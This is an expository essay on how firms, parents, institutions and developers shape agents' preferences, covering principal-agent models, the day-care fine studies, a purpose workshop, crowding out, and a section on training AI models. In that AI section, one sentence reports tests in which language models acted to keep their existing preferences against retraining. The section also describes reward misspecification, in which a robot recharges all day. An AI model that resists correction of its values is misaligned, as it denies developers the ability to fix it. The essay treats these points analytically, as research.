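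Ghatak and Wahhaj predict that once workers' alternatives are good enough to constrain the firm, further improvements in them will lead it to use less guilt and more inspiration. They compared this prediction with a survey of management practices in over 10,000 organisations in 20 countries, using the share of employees with higher education as a proxy for how good workers' alternatives were. The pattern broadly fits the prediction, though its statistical strength depends on how they define a tight labour market. They say the comparison cannot show causation. It is also unclear from the survey whether managers track performance to make employees feel guilty or simply to know who is working.

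### A principal who wants the agent to do well

The principal in Kotsidis's model cares about what happens to the agent but earns nothing from his work. She worries that he gives too much weight to the present. He can choose a tempting action, such as smoking, which brings him a benefit b1 now and a harm b2 one period later, or a far-sighted action, such as not smoking, which brings neither.

Before the agent chooses, the principal can instil in him a liking n for the far-sighted action, at a cost C(n) to herself. Although the liking is for the action itself, it counts as a change of preferences because the material results and the agent's beliefs stay the same.

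The principal and the agent both discount the future by a factor δ per period. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 10 next period counts as 9 now. Both are also present-biased, so they multiply everything in the future by a further factor between 0 and 1. This factor is β for the agent and α for the principal, and a smaller number means a stronger bias.

When the agent chooses, the tempting action is worth b1 − βδb2 to him, and the far-sighted action is worth n. The principal decides one period earlier, when the benefit and the cost both lie in the future, so α reduces them equally. For her the tempting action is worth αδ(b1 − δb2), and she wants him to avoid it if δb2 is greater than b1. They disagree when δb2 is greater than b1 but βδb2 is smaller than b1. In that case the smallest liking that changes his choice is

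n = b1 − βδb2.

She will not instil more than this, since any more would cost her something and change nothing. She will instil this much if

C(n) < αδ(δb2 − b1).

Suppose a cigarette habit gives the agent a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 15 later, with β = 0.5 and α = δ = 1. He counts the later harm as 7.5, so smoking is worth 2.5 to him. To make him abstain, the principal must instil a liking for not smoking worth 2.5. She counts the later harm in full, so she sees a gain of 5 if he abstains. The liking is worth instilling if she gives up less than 2 for each unit of it. If she were as biased as he is, with α = 0.5, she would still want him to abstain, but the liking would be worth instilling only if she gave up less than 1 per unit.

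In Kotsidis's model, the principal cannot cure the agent's impatience directly. He argues that present bias is an innate impulse, whereas people can learn to like a particular action. He adds that the model would still apply if a cure were possible but too expensive. Too strong a liking would do harm. An agent with a liking of 6 for abstinence would refuse a pleasure worth 10 now even if the later harm were only 9.

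### How a harsher penalty can weaken the liking

In this model, a parent teaches a child to dislike smoking more strongly as the harm from smoking increases, but only up to a point. The table keeps the numbers from the smoking example, varies the later cost and assumes that each unit of liking costs the principal 1.

| Later cost of smoking | Liking needed | Gain if the agent abstains | Liking instilled |
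|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At a later cost of 12, the principal would have to spend 4 to gain 2, so she does nothing and the agent smokes. Instilling the liking becomes worthwhile once the later cost passes about 13.3. Beyond that point, the higher the later cost, the weaker the liking she needs to instill, because fear of that cost already partly deters the agent from smoking. At 20, the agent abstains without her help.

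Suppose a government raises the later cost of smoking from 14 to 18, perhaps by charging smokers more for health insurance. Parents now instil a liking for abstinence of 1 instead of 3, and their children still do not smoke. If a later government repeals the charge, these children start smoking, because smoking is now worth 3 to them and abstinence only 1. Children whose parents never expected the charge would have had a liking of 3 and abstained.

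This is a form of crowding out, in which an outside incentive reduces non-monetary motivation. Here the children like abstinence less because their parents had less reason to teach it, not because the charge offends them or changes how they see smoking. An experiment that fines adults and measures their response over a few weeks would miss this effect, which could take a generation to appear.

Kotsidis then lets the later cost vary, and only the agent can foresee it when he chooses. The principal knows its average and spread, and picks one level of liking for all cases. The agent will therefore sometimes give in when she would have wanted him to resist. A stronger temptation can make this more common even when she works harder against it. In one of Kotsidis's examples, the immediate benefit rises from 4 to 6 and she nearly triples the liking, but the chance that the agent goes against her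 wishes rises from about 16 to 23 per cent.

If the later cost rises on average and its spread stays the same, the principal may instil less liking, but the agent does what she wants more often, provided the average was already high enough for her to oppose the tempting action. This need not hold if the spread also grows. In another example, the average rises from 5.5 to 7 and the standard deviation from 0.4 to 1. The principal cuts the liking from 1.38 to 0.67 because, with costs so scattered, each extra unit changes the agent's choice less often. Kotsidis reports that compliance falls from 0.742 to 0.496, but the second figure excludes cases where the cost is so high that the agent would abstain anyway. If they are included, compliance falls to about 0.63, so the drop is less than half as large.

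Kotsidis applies this to a government that raises the penalties for tax evasion while cutting the number of audits. The few evaders it catches pay more and the rest pay no penalty, so the cost of evasion is less predictable. He suggests that people might then evade more, partly because less effort goes into teaching them a duty to pay. He derives this possibility from the model and has no data on how parents or governments respond to penalties.

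### Who gains from the change

In the wage illustration the firm keeps the whole gain. The worker has a utility of 0 both as an outsider and as an insider, because the firm never pays her more than she needs to stay. As an insider she finds hard work less unpleasant, but she earns 0.73 less on average, which exactly cancels that benefit. She would share the gain only if she could bargain for part of it.

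Kotsidis's principal spends her own resources to spare the agent a loss, but the technique would serve a selfish principal just as well. Suppose smoking gives the agent a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 25 later. With β = 0.5 he counts the later harm as 12.5 and does not smoke. A tobacco company that would earn 5 from him could instil a liking of 2.5 for smoking, and it would profit if each unit of liking cost less than 2. The benevolent principal was willing to pay up to the same price for a change of the same size to stop him from smoking. Counting the later harm in full, she saved him 5, while the company leaves him 15 worse off.

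Even the benevolent principal judges the agent's welfare by her own standard. In the first smoking example, smoking was worth 2.5 to him when he chose, and after her intervention abstaining gives him a satisfaction of 2.5, so by his own reckoning he is no better off at that moment. She ignores that satisfaction and counts only the pleasure of smoking and its later harm. A patient who later develops no lung disease may well agree with her, but in the model her view is correct by assumption, without any argument for it.

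Both models also assume that the principal knows a reliable way to change preferences and what it costs. Kotsidis's principal can choose the exact strength of the liking at a fixed price per unit. Akerlof and Kranton cite laboratory experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even when the experimenters had told them the groups were random. These experiments suggest that attachments form easily, but they don't measure how much a firm would have to spend to lower its wage bill by a given amount. Neither model lets the agent resist the change or choose how far to internalise the norm.

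In the wage illustration, whether training pays depends heavily on how reliably it works. Suppose high revenue exceeds low revenue by 4, and a training programme turns only some outsiders into insiders. The firm cannot tell which ones, so it must offer everyone the same contract. If it offers the insider's wages, the remaining outsiders will take the job and choose low effort, since that gives them a utility of 0.25. The firm saves 0.73 on each worker the programme has changed, but for each of the others it loses 2 in expected revenue and saves only 1.09 in wages. Even if the training is free, the firm gains only if the programme works on more than about 55 per cent of workers. Neither model provides estimates of such effects, but experiments on fines and on workshops about a firm's purpose can help to estimate them.

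## Does the agent have a say in the change?

The worker in Akerlof and Kranton's model cannot resist when the firm turns her into an insider. In *Trust in Agency*, Casadesus-Masanell (2004) observes that many contracts pay a fixed sum regardless of results, which makes sense only if the principal trusts the agent to work without a bonus. He analyses norms, ethical standards and altruism as possible sources of this trust. In *The Firm as a Socialization Device*, Ramalingam and Rauh build on his account of ethical standards, in which the principal sets a standard of effort and the agent decides how far to adopt it as his own.

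### Why a capacity for guilt can pay

In Ramalingam and Rauh's version, the agent moves first by choosing a degree of internalisation λ. It can be zero, in which case he will feel no guilt, or as large as he likes. The principal observes λ, offers a contract and announces a work ethic v, the effort she wants him to aim for. The agent then accepts or refuses. If he accepts and exerts effort t, his guilt is ½λ(v − t)², so missing the standard by twice as much makes him feel four times as guilty.

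Ramalingam and Rauh explain how someone could choose how guilty to feel by borrowing an idea from the economist Julio Rotemberg, who imagined a person with two selves. A selfish inner self, which cares about pay and effort but ignores guilt, shapes the person's preferences. It then hands control to an outer self, which acts on those preferences and feels the guilt. The inner self cannot quickly change the preferences again, so the choice is binding.

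Their model has two tasks. Here is a simplified illustration with one. Each unit of effort produces output worth b to the principal and effort costs the agent ½t². His pay is a flat salary, and he would get 0 elsewhere. If he accepts the job, he makes the sum of effort cost and guilt as small as possible, which gives

t = λv/(1 + λ).

Effort and guilt then cost him ½λv²/(1 + λ) in total, and this is the lowest salary he will accept. The principal's profit is bλv/(1 + λ) minus that salary, and it is largest when v = b. She therefore asks for the efficient level of effort, at which one more unit would cost the agent as much as it produces. His material gain, meaning his salary minus the cost of his effort, is ½λb²/(1 + λ)². With b = 10, the results are:

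| Internalisation λ | Effort | Salary | Cost of effort | Guilt | Agent's material gain | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 37.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 45 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 45 |

An agent who feels no guilt would do nothing for a flat salary, so nobody would pay him one. An agent who feels some guilt will work, but the principal has to pay him for both the effort and the guilt. The inner self counts the payment for guilt as pure gain. But an agent who internalises the standard very strongly nearly meets it, so he feels little guilt and is paid little for it. The inner self therefore does best at an intermediate strength of internalisation, λ = 1, where effort is half the efficient level.

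Miettinen finds the same pattern in his model, where the agent does not choose how prone he is to guilt. In the simplest example, the agent's material gain is largest when his proneness to guilt is 2, and it shrinks towards zero as that proneness rises without limit. Miettinen begins with Huckleberry Finn, who sees no use in learning to do right when it is troublesome and "the wages is just the same". He replies that the wages will differ if employers can tell who would feel bad about doing wrong.

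The result depends on that condition, and on the agent's inability to change his mind later. If the inner self could cut λ from 1 to 0 after signing, the agent would collect 25 and do no work, and a principal who expected this would offer him nothing. Ramalingam and Rauh assume that only honest people can show that they are honest. They cite research by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, who reported that after a brief encounter people were good at predicting which strangers would cooperate in a game that rewards cheating. In the illustration, the principal pays 25 for output worth 50, so she would break even if half of the agents she hired were faking. But a faker gains 25 and an honest agent only 12.5, so people have a good reason to learn to fake.

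The agent also gains only if his guilt doesn't count. In every row of the table, his material gain equals his guilt, so subtracting the guilt leaves him with what he would have had elsewhere. Ramalingam and Rauh defend leaving out the guilt by citing Akerlof, who wrote in 1983 that most people try to choose values for their children, and perhaps for themselves, that will help them get along economically. This is easier to believe of parents than of people choosing for themselves. A father may want his daughter to be conscientious because conscientious people find work, and accept that she will sometimes feel guilty. But in that case the father takes the place of the inner self, and the daughter, who will feel the guilt, has no say.

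### Employees and contractors

Ramalingam and Rauh use the model to ask when someone should work as an employee and when as an independent contractor. In their version, the agent both produces something and looks after an asset, for example by making a product and building up its brand. No court could measure the state of the brand, so no contract can reward him for improving it. They call the arrangement a "firm" if the principal owns the brand and a "market" if the agent does.

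If the principal paid an employee a bonus for production, he would neglect the brand, which would ruin her. She therefore pays him a flat salary and relies on guilt. The employee chooses λ = 4/3, and his total effort is again half the efficient level. He has no reason to prefer either task, so the principal can tell him to divide his time in the efficient ratio of three parts production to one part maintenance. A contractor looks after the brand because he owns it, so the principal can safely pay him a bonus for production, but the bonus exposes him to risk.

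The comparison turns on what they call subjective risk, k, which is higher if performance is harder to measure or if the agent dislikes risk more. An employee would supply an effort of 0.67 from guilt alone, and the two parties together gain 0.5, whatever the value of k. Their formulas give these figures for a contractor:

| Subjective risk k | Bonus per unit of measured output | Effort from guilt alone | Joint gain |
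|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.379 |

The market does better when k is below 4/7 (about 0.57), and the firm does better above that. Guilt usually motivates employees more than contractors, which is why Ramalingam and Rauh call the firm a socialisation device. But when k is below about 0.19, the principal relies on a strong bonus and sets an undemanding work ethic, which the contractor internalises so deeply that guilt would motivate him more than it motivates an employee. Casadesus-Masanell likewise finds that larger bonuses do not always come with more effort.

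Ramalingam and Rauh calculate these joint gains by adding the principal's profit to the agent's material gain, which leaves out guilt. If we subtract the guilt and keep everyone's choices the same, the joint gain in the firm falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the market does better until k reaches 2. So when k is between 4/7 and 2, the firm does better than the market only if we ignore its employees' guilt.

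The sociologist Mark Granovetter complained that some economists imagine employees simply absorbing the interests of their firm. Ramalingam and Rauh think the model answers this criticism, because its employees absorb those interests only in part. If they absorbed them completely, they would have no material gain. This result follows from assuming that people calculate which values will benefit them materially, an assumption they do not test. They cite a survey of research in which loyal conduct at work went together with monetary rewards. Workers may have become loyal for the money, but firms may also have rewarded workers who were loyal anyway.

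### Choosing an outlook

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) give a more general account of how people choose their own preferences. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview judges the life it would lead to from both her present worldview and the new one. Her "mindset flexibility" determines how much each judgement counts.

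Suppose Ann, the card player whose parents sent her on a music course, could decide for herself whether to become a concert lover. An evening of cards is worth 6 to her now and a concert 3. On function A, a concert would be worth 7 to her after the course. If w is the weight she gives to her present outlook, a life of concerts is worth

7(1 − w) + 3w = 7 − 4w.

This is more than 6 only if w is below 0.25. A flexible Ann takes the course and an inflexible Ann stays with her cards, though both know how much they would come to enjoy concerts. Under function B, where a concert would be worth only 4 to her after the course, she refuses no matter how flexible she is. The theory therefore assumes that Ann, unlike an observer, can compare her enjoyment under the two outlooks.

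Someone who chooses every step of a change in her outlook may still end up somewhere she would not have wanted to be at the start. In an appendix, Bernheim and colleagues analyse a person who can mix two worldviews, one of which makes everything more enjoyable. For example, a new outlook might make Ann enjoy both cards and concerts more, especially concerts. She can adopt a little of it and go on playing cards, which she now enjoys more. From there, another step looks attractive. Eventually she gives up cards for concerts, though she ranked concerts lower under her original outlook. In the model, this happens even if she foresees the whole path and gives little weight to the outlook she is moving towards, as long as she gives it some.

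### When the developer chooses

Ann can at least decline the course. An AI model has no preferences before its first training, so it has no basis for accepting or refusing that training, which then sets its dispositions directly. In the principal-agent model, internalisation stays partial only because the agent chooses λ. If the principal in the one-task illustration chose λ instead, she would make it as large as she could. Effort would rise from 5 towards the efficient level of 10, and her profit from 25 towards 50, while the agent's material gain would fall from 12.5 towards zero.

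A human agent would still need a salary that covered his effort. A developer faces no participation constraint, since the AI model has no other job to go to. She is limited instead by the difficulty of stating which values she wants the model to have and getting it to acquire them.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws a similar contrast. People bring their own values to a job, so an employer and an employee may disagree from the start. An AI system, he argues, has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it. It can still work against its principal, because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. He adds that a badly specified objective can be enough to create a principal-agent problem with an AI system. Conflicting aims between people are not enough on their own, because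 a principal with all the relevant information could in theory write a contract that solved the problem. LaCroix's argument is about where an AI system's values come from, so it doesn't show that a trained system has no stable dispositions of its own, or that any it has are the ones the developer intended.

Even a developer who could state her aim perfectly might not want to use it as the reward function. The researchers Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied this question, which has become known as the optimal reward problem. Let F measure how well the system's behaviour serves the designer. The optimal reward function is

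R* = the R that maximises the expected value of F when the system learns from R.

R* need not be the same as F if the system has limited foresight or limited time to learn.

Suppose a delivery robot plans only one action ahead. Its battery lasts for 10 deliveries, and it has time for 60 actions a day. The designer cares only about parcels. If she gives the robot 1 point per parcel, it never recharges, because recharging delivers nothing, and it stops after 10 parcels. If she adds 2 points for recharging when the battery is nearly empty, it delivers 55. The robot serves her better when it values recharging, even though she doesn't value recharging for its own sake. A robot that planned the whole day ahead would not need the extra points. Much like the designer, the parent in Kotsidis's model teaches a short-sighted child to like not smoking.

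The extra reward can also produce the wrong preferences. If the designer forgets to write "when the battery is nearly empty", the robot earns 2 points each time it plugs itself in and only 1 for a parcel, so it recharges all day. It has acquired the preferences she specified, but she did not intend them. When developers train a system on examples instead of an explicit rule, the system may also extend the examples to new cases in ways they did not expect.

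### Teaching a language model what to value

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tried to give specific economic preferences to a language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and had it play the manager of a firm. In each of 1,000 problems it chose between two and five options that differed in what they brought to shareholders, employees, consumers and society. Foster and Rawski then looked for the utility function that best explained its choices, using the form

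U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here each W is what one group gets, and each θ is that group's weight. The weights add up to 1. If ρ equals 1, only the weighted total matters. The lower ρ is, the more the manager prefers the groups to fare equally.

One of their example problems asks the model to set a wage. Consumers get $1,290 and society $1,563 under every option, so only shareholders and employees are affected. Foster and Rawski also defined three target utility functions, and for this problem each of them favours a different wage:

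| Wage | Shareholders get | Employees get | Target that favours this wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.07 | $2,029 | $446 | For-profit: all weight on shareholders |
| $8.03 | $1,564 | $912 | None |
| $8.19 | $1,486 | $989 | Symmetric: equal weights, ρ = 0.75 |
| $11.32 | About $0 | $2,507 | Non-profit: no weight on shareholders, ρ = 0.25 |

The problem states what each group will get, so the model's choice depends less on guesses about consequences than the offers in Manski's ultimatum game did. Another common difficulty is that someone who chooses erratically looks much like someone who hardly cares. Foster and Rawski separate the two by using the known value of a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. In their formula, the model picks an option worth one unit more than the alternative 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5.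 This assumes that temperature affects the choice between whole options in the way the formula describes, although it works on one word at a time.

With neutral instructions, the model put employees and shareholders ahead of consumers and society. Foster and Rawski next tried prompting, or writing the desired priorities into the model's instructions, which moved its choices in the intended direction, but imperfectly. In one case, a model instructed to put shareholder returns first argued for "a more balanced approach" and picked an option that brought shareholders $732 and employees $1,627.

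Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, produced more stable preferences than prompting alone, and they were closer to the targets. For each of 10,000 problems, Foster and Rawski supplied one answer that chose the best option under the target utility function and one that chose another option at random. They trained the model to produce answers like the first.

Fine-tuning also changed answers that had nothing to do with running a firm. Foster and Rawski gave the models a personality questionnaire with 100 statements. Compared with the original model, the for-profit version gave significantly different answers to 73, the symmetric version to 24 and the non-profit version to 76. The non-profit version had learned to give shareholders no weight, yet its answers showed much more willingness to use flattery to get a raise. Its agreement with wanting to live in a very expensive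 neighbourhood rose from 1.06 to 3.73. A language model's answers about itself are weak evidence of how it will act, and larger models may respond differently to the same training. But the result fits the worry about examples, because Foster and Rawski specified only how the model should weigh four groups, and the training changed other things as well.

A developer who notices such side effects can retrain the model, but by then the model already has preferences. Researchers have reported tests in which language models acted to keep their existing preferences.

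### Foresight, refusal and exit

How much say someone has depends on whether they can foresee the change, refuse it and leave. The answers vary within each row of this table, but the differences between the rows are large:

| Whose preferences change | Can they foresee it? | Can they refuse it? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Often in outline | Yes, by turning down the job or by complying without internalising | Usually, if another job is available |
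| Child | Hardly | Only in part | Not before growing up |
| Platform user | Seldom in any detail | Only if they notice it | Usually, at some inconvenience |
| AI model | Only if it has information about its training | Only if the developer lets it | No |

The agent in Ramalingam and Rauh's model is in a better position than any of these. He knows what each degree of internalisation will bring him, he can choose zero, and he can still turn down the contract afterwards. A West Point cadet comes closest, since the academy's methods are well known, but can hardly know at eighteen what it will be like to care about an officer's ideals. The right to refuse is also worth less to an employee with no good alternative, like the worker in Ghatak and Wahhaj's example whom guilt left worse off.

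A platform user who doesn't notice that her tastes are changing has no reason to close her account, even though being able to close it at any time seems to give her more freedom than a child has. Leaving also doesn't restore her earlier tastes. Preferences that pass Bowles's check carry over into other situations, so the more thoroughly an outside party has changed someone, the less she can undo by leaving. In Casadesus-Masanell's account, guilt is valuable to the agent because it persists in the same way, since no one would pay for guilt that the agent could switch off.

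Refusal protects people best before the change, when they know least about it. If they are asked afterwards, they understand the change better, but it has shaped the values they use to judge it. For example, a grown child who thanks her parents for making her conscientious is judging what they did by values they gave her. A developer could likewise ask a trained model whether it accepts further training and respect the answer, but earlier training would have shaped that answer, perhaps in ways the developer never intended.

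## Do organisations and institutions really change what people want?

Choosing at random who encounters an organisation helps show whether it changes what people want. In *Meaning at Work*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025) randomly selected which employees a large consumer-goods company invited to a voluntary workshop on their purpose in life. They found that attending made people about 5 percentage points more likely to leave the company. Simply comparing those who chose to attend with those who did not could have suggested that the workshop made people more loyal, because attendees were 7 points less likely to leave over the next year, but these volunteers were already much more likely to stay before the workshop.

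Even a randomised trial shows only that the organisation had some effect, not that it changed what people want. If it pays a bonus, people may work harder for the money, so the researcher needs to see how they behave once everyone faces the same incentives again. The difference should last, since a stirring speech can affect people for an afternoon. The researcher also has to rule out a change in beliefs and, if some people leave, distinguish changes in individuals from the effect of those departures. A tough training course might raise average effort by driving out the laziest tenth of a workforce, without changing anybody.

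Paying people in the same way is also not enough if their settings differ, because a setting limits what they can do for others. The economist Joel Sobel has argued that markets can make people look selfish without changing their preferences. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 dollars for a coat that costs the seller nothing, and the seller thinks 50 is fair. If she is the only seller, she asks for 50. If nine others are selling coats too and she holds out for 50, she loses the sale to somebody who asks for 45, and the buyer gets a cheap coat anyway. Since she can't bring about a fair price, she may as well undercut the others, and the price falls towards zero, as it would among ten selfish sellers. She still thinks 50 is fair, and would ask for it again if the other sellers left.

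### A workshop on purpose

The company, which has about 124,000 employees, designed the "Discover Your Purpose" workshop itself. It draws on logotherapy, a treatment developed by the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl from the idea that people mainly seek meaning in life. Participants spend two weeks on readings and exercises, then meet for a day in small groups and tell four stories, about their childhood, a hard challenge, an interest outside work and a success. They use these stories to write a sentence that begins "My purpose is to". The company's head of human resources, who had loved fireworks as a child, chose "to be a firework artist" and compared a firework display to coordinating the creativity of many employees.

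The company asks participants whether they can pursue their own purpose in their present job, and some decide they can't. Unlike West Point, it does not tell them what to value.

Ashraf and colleagues randomised the invitations among 2,976 white-collar employees in 14 countries (their table of the sample lists 2,967) and followed them for two years, during which the control group received no invitation. About 65 per cent of those invited attended, so the researchers give two estimates for each outcome. One compares everyone who was invited with everyone who was not. The other is larger because it attributes the whole difference to the people who attended.

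| Outcome | Control group | Effect of an invitation | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the company within a year | 13.2% | +2.8 points | +5.1 points |
| Rated below standard | 10.4% | −2.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Rated above standard | 12.1% | −0.4 points | −1.0 points |
| Received a bonus | 75.8% | +3.4 points | +6.7 points |

The changes among the best performers are too small to distinguish from zero. The workshop raised average performance by improving the weakest performers, whereas bonuses usually have the most effect on people who already do well.

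Fewer people performed badly partly because bad performers left. To measure this, Ashraf and colleagues repeated the comparison using the rating each worker had received before the experiment. Those ratings are fixed, so if a gap opens between the two groups in the average past rating of workers still at the company, it must be because of who left. By this method, departures explain 1.3 of the 2.6 points, and workers who stayed and improved explain the other half. The split is only a best guess, since the 1.3 has a standard error of 1.0, and departures might account for none of the fall or all of it. Departures explain about two-thirds of the rise in bonuses. Total pay rose by about 1 per cent, which could easily be chance, although an earlier version of the paper (2024) reported a rise of 4 per cent.

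Six months after the workshop, the researchers asked employees to rank twelve things they might want from a job. Employees invited to the workshop ranked helping others, being useful to society and learning new skills higher than the control group did, and ranked work-life balance and job security lower. Men and women in the invited group also differed less on nine of the twelve. The parental leave rate was 2.5 per cent among men in the control group, and an invitation raised it by 1.3 percentage points, though the evidence for this effect is weak.

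Sobel's explanation does not account for these differences, because both groups worked for the same company under the same pay rules, and managers could not count attendance towards a promotion. A change in beliefs is harder to exclude, and the researchers' own model comes close to describing one. In it, a worker draws a certain amount of meaning m from each job. The workshop leaves m unchanged but raises λ, her ability to see that meaning. With suitable units, a job with fixed pay S is worth S + 1 + λm to her, once she has chosen how hard to work.

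Suppose her present job has fixed pay of 0.8 and a meaning of 0.2, and another job would offer 0.5 and 0.7. If λ is 0.5, her present job is worth 1.9 and the other 1.85, so she stays. If the workshop raises λ to 1, the jobs are worth 2.0 and 2.2, and she leaves. A worker whose present job has more meaning than the alternatives stays and works harder, because effort now feels less burdensome. On this account, the workshop taught both workers something about jobs and about themselves, much as the scan taught the smoker something about her lungs.

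The new rankings suggest that the workshop may have done more than this, but they are weaker evidence than the personnel records. Only about 44 per cent of employees answered the survey, and it went out after most of the extra departures, so some of the difference may come from who was left to answer. After a day spent discussing their purpose, participants may also have known which answers sound admirable. By Bowles's test, new preferences should show up outside the setting where people acquired them. Of 99 participants who described how they had used their purpose statement, nearly half gave an example from their personal lives rather than from work, which is promising but relies on their own accounts.

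### The day-care fine in Haifa

Parents at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini tested whether a fine would make the parents more punctual. Six of ten centres introduced a fine and four did not, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center. For the first four weeks, the researchers counted late arrivals and no centre charged a fine. For the next twelve weeks, the six centres charged about three dollars to any parent who came more than ten minutes late.

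More parents came late after the centres introduced the fine. According to a summary by Zviran, an Israeli consultancy, each centre averaged about 8 late pickups a week before the fine and about twice that by the end. The centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but the number of late pickups did not go down.

Without those last weeks, the result would be weak evidence about preferences. A considerate parent might have thought that her three dollars made up for the teacher's time. She would then have come late because it seemed to do less harm, even though she cared about the teacher as much as ever. As in Sobel's explanation, the same concern for others would have led to different behaviour in a different setting. But once the fine was removed, late parents were again taking up the teacher's time without paying for it, so a parent whose concerns and beliefs had not changed should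 have gone back to being punctual. The natural reading of the title is that parents had come to see the extra time as something they could buy, and still saw it that way when the price fell to zero.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty may change what people know. A day-care centre's rules may leave unclear what happens to parents who are often late. Before the fine, a mother might have worried that the centre would refuse to keep her child. The fine was only three dollars, so she would have learned that the centre considered lateness a minor matter, and she would still have known this after the fine ended. Her preferences need not have changed. The counts of late arrivals fit this explanation as well as they fit a lost sense of duty. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to ask parents what they expected to happen if they were often late. They also recorded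 late arrivals for only about four weeks after the fine ended, too short a time to tell whether punctuality would have returned.

Late pickups fell, however, when the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction* (2014), Deschamps and Pénin report a drop of nearly 40 per cent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They give three reasons why the result differed from Haifa's. The town consulted parents before introducing the fine. It told them about the trouble lateness caused staff, rather than the cost to the town. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with the threat of excluding the child as a last resort.

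The town made all these changes at once, and Deschamps and Pénin compare it only with the same town a year earlier, so nobody can say which change mattered. A steeper fine and the threat of exclusion would deter even a parent who didn't care about the staff. Parents in Asnières were also unusually punctual to begin with. Their 159 late pickups a month come to about five per centre, fewer than a centre in Haifa had in a week.

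Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to replicate the Haifa result with written scenarios. They asked people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, how late they would expect to be. Fines reduced the lateness people expected, and the researchers saw no sign that people became less concerned about the morality of being late. This is some evidence against the idea that people treat a duty as a purchase as soon as they hear of a fine. It is weaker evidence about parents who gradually get used to paying a fine over twelve weeks, since people may not foresee such a change in themselves.

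### When incentives weaken or strengthen other motives

Crowding out occurs whenever an incentive works less well than it would among people who care only about themselves, even if it doesn't backfire. Suppose volunteers at a charity each give 10 hours a month out of goodwill. If the charity starts to pay them, they lose enough goodwill to withdraw 4 of those hours, but each dollar of hourly pay adds one hour. At 2 dollars an hour they work 8 hours, less than they did for free. At 6 dollars they work 12 hours, so the payment appears to succeed, although it crowds out as much goodwill as the 2-dollar wage did.

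Deschamps and Pénin describe studies with a similar pattern. In early research on blood donation, moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, and larger payments increased it again. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini found much the same among children who collected money for charity.

The best-known survey of this research, *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), reviewed fifty experiments. It found that incentives often affected people's altruism, ethical norms or wish to serve the public. Incentives usually weakened these motives but sometimes strengthened them, an effect economists call crowding in.

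Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose four ways an incentive can crowd out other motives, and most of them do not require a lasting change in what people want. First, people may infer something from the incentive about whoever introduced it, as when an employee whose boss starts to check her hours concludes that the boss distrusts her. This is a change in belief. Consistent with this, Deschamps and Pénin describe research by Mulder and colleagues in which penalties in a cooperation game led players to expect less cooperation from the others, and did the most damage where trust had been high. Second, an incentive may frame the situation so that people think a different kind of behaviour is appropriate, though this effect may not last. Third, it may annoy people who dislike control, a preference they may have had before the incentive was introduced. Fourth, it may affect how people learn new preferences,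 and only this possibility directly concerns a change in preferences. The survey therefore gives good reason to expect bonuses and fines to interfere with other motives, but evidence of crowding out in an experiment is not necessarily evidence of a change in what people want.

Crowding in matters just as much to a principal who has to choose between pay and persuasion. A bonus may strengthen a worker's motivation if she takes it as recognition of her conscientiousness. Deschamps and Pénin note that a fine is less likely to have this effect, but they think the fine in Asnières may have strengthened parents' sense of duty because the town presented it as a matter of respect for the staff. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes likewise argue that incentives and social motives can support each other if fines and subsidies are well designed. Bowles developed the point in a later book, *The Moral Economy* (reviewed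 in Kranton 2021). On this view, the firm in the earlier example might have paid its bonus without destroying its workers' pride if it had introduced the bonus differently.

### Schools and mentors

Schools and mentoring programmes try to shape people, and researchers can observe the results in other settings. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new school textbooks with the stated aim of shaping young people's ideology. Provinces adopted them in different years. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the textbooks from that of other changes in China at the time.

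For example, suppose one province switches to the new textbooks in a certain year and its neighbour does not. In the first province, students who start school just after the switch score 6 points higher on a scale of trust in the government than those who started the year before. In the second, the later students score only 2 points higher. This suggests that trust in the first province would have risen by 2 points anyway, so we can attribute the other 4 to the textbooks, as long as nothing else happened there that year to affect students' views.

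Cantoni and colleagues first read government documents to find out what the reform was meant to achieve, and checked that the textbooks had changed accordingly. They found that students' attitudes had often moved in the direction the government wanted. Students who had used the new books had a more favourable view of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on students' behaviour was mixed.

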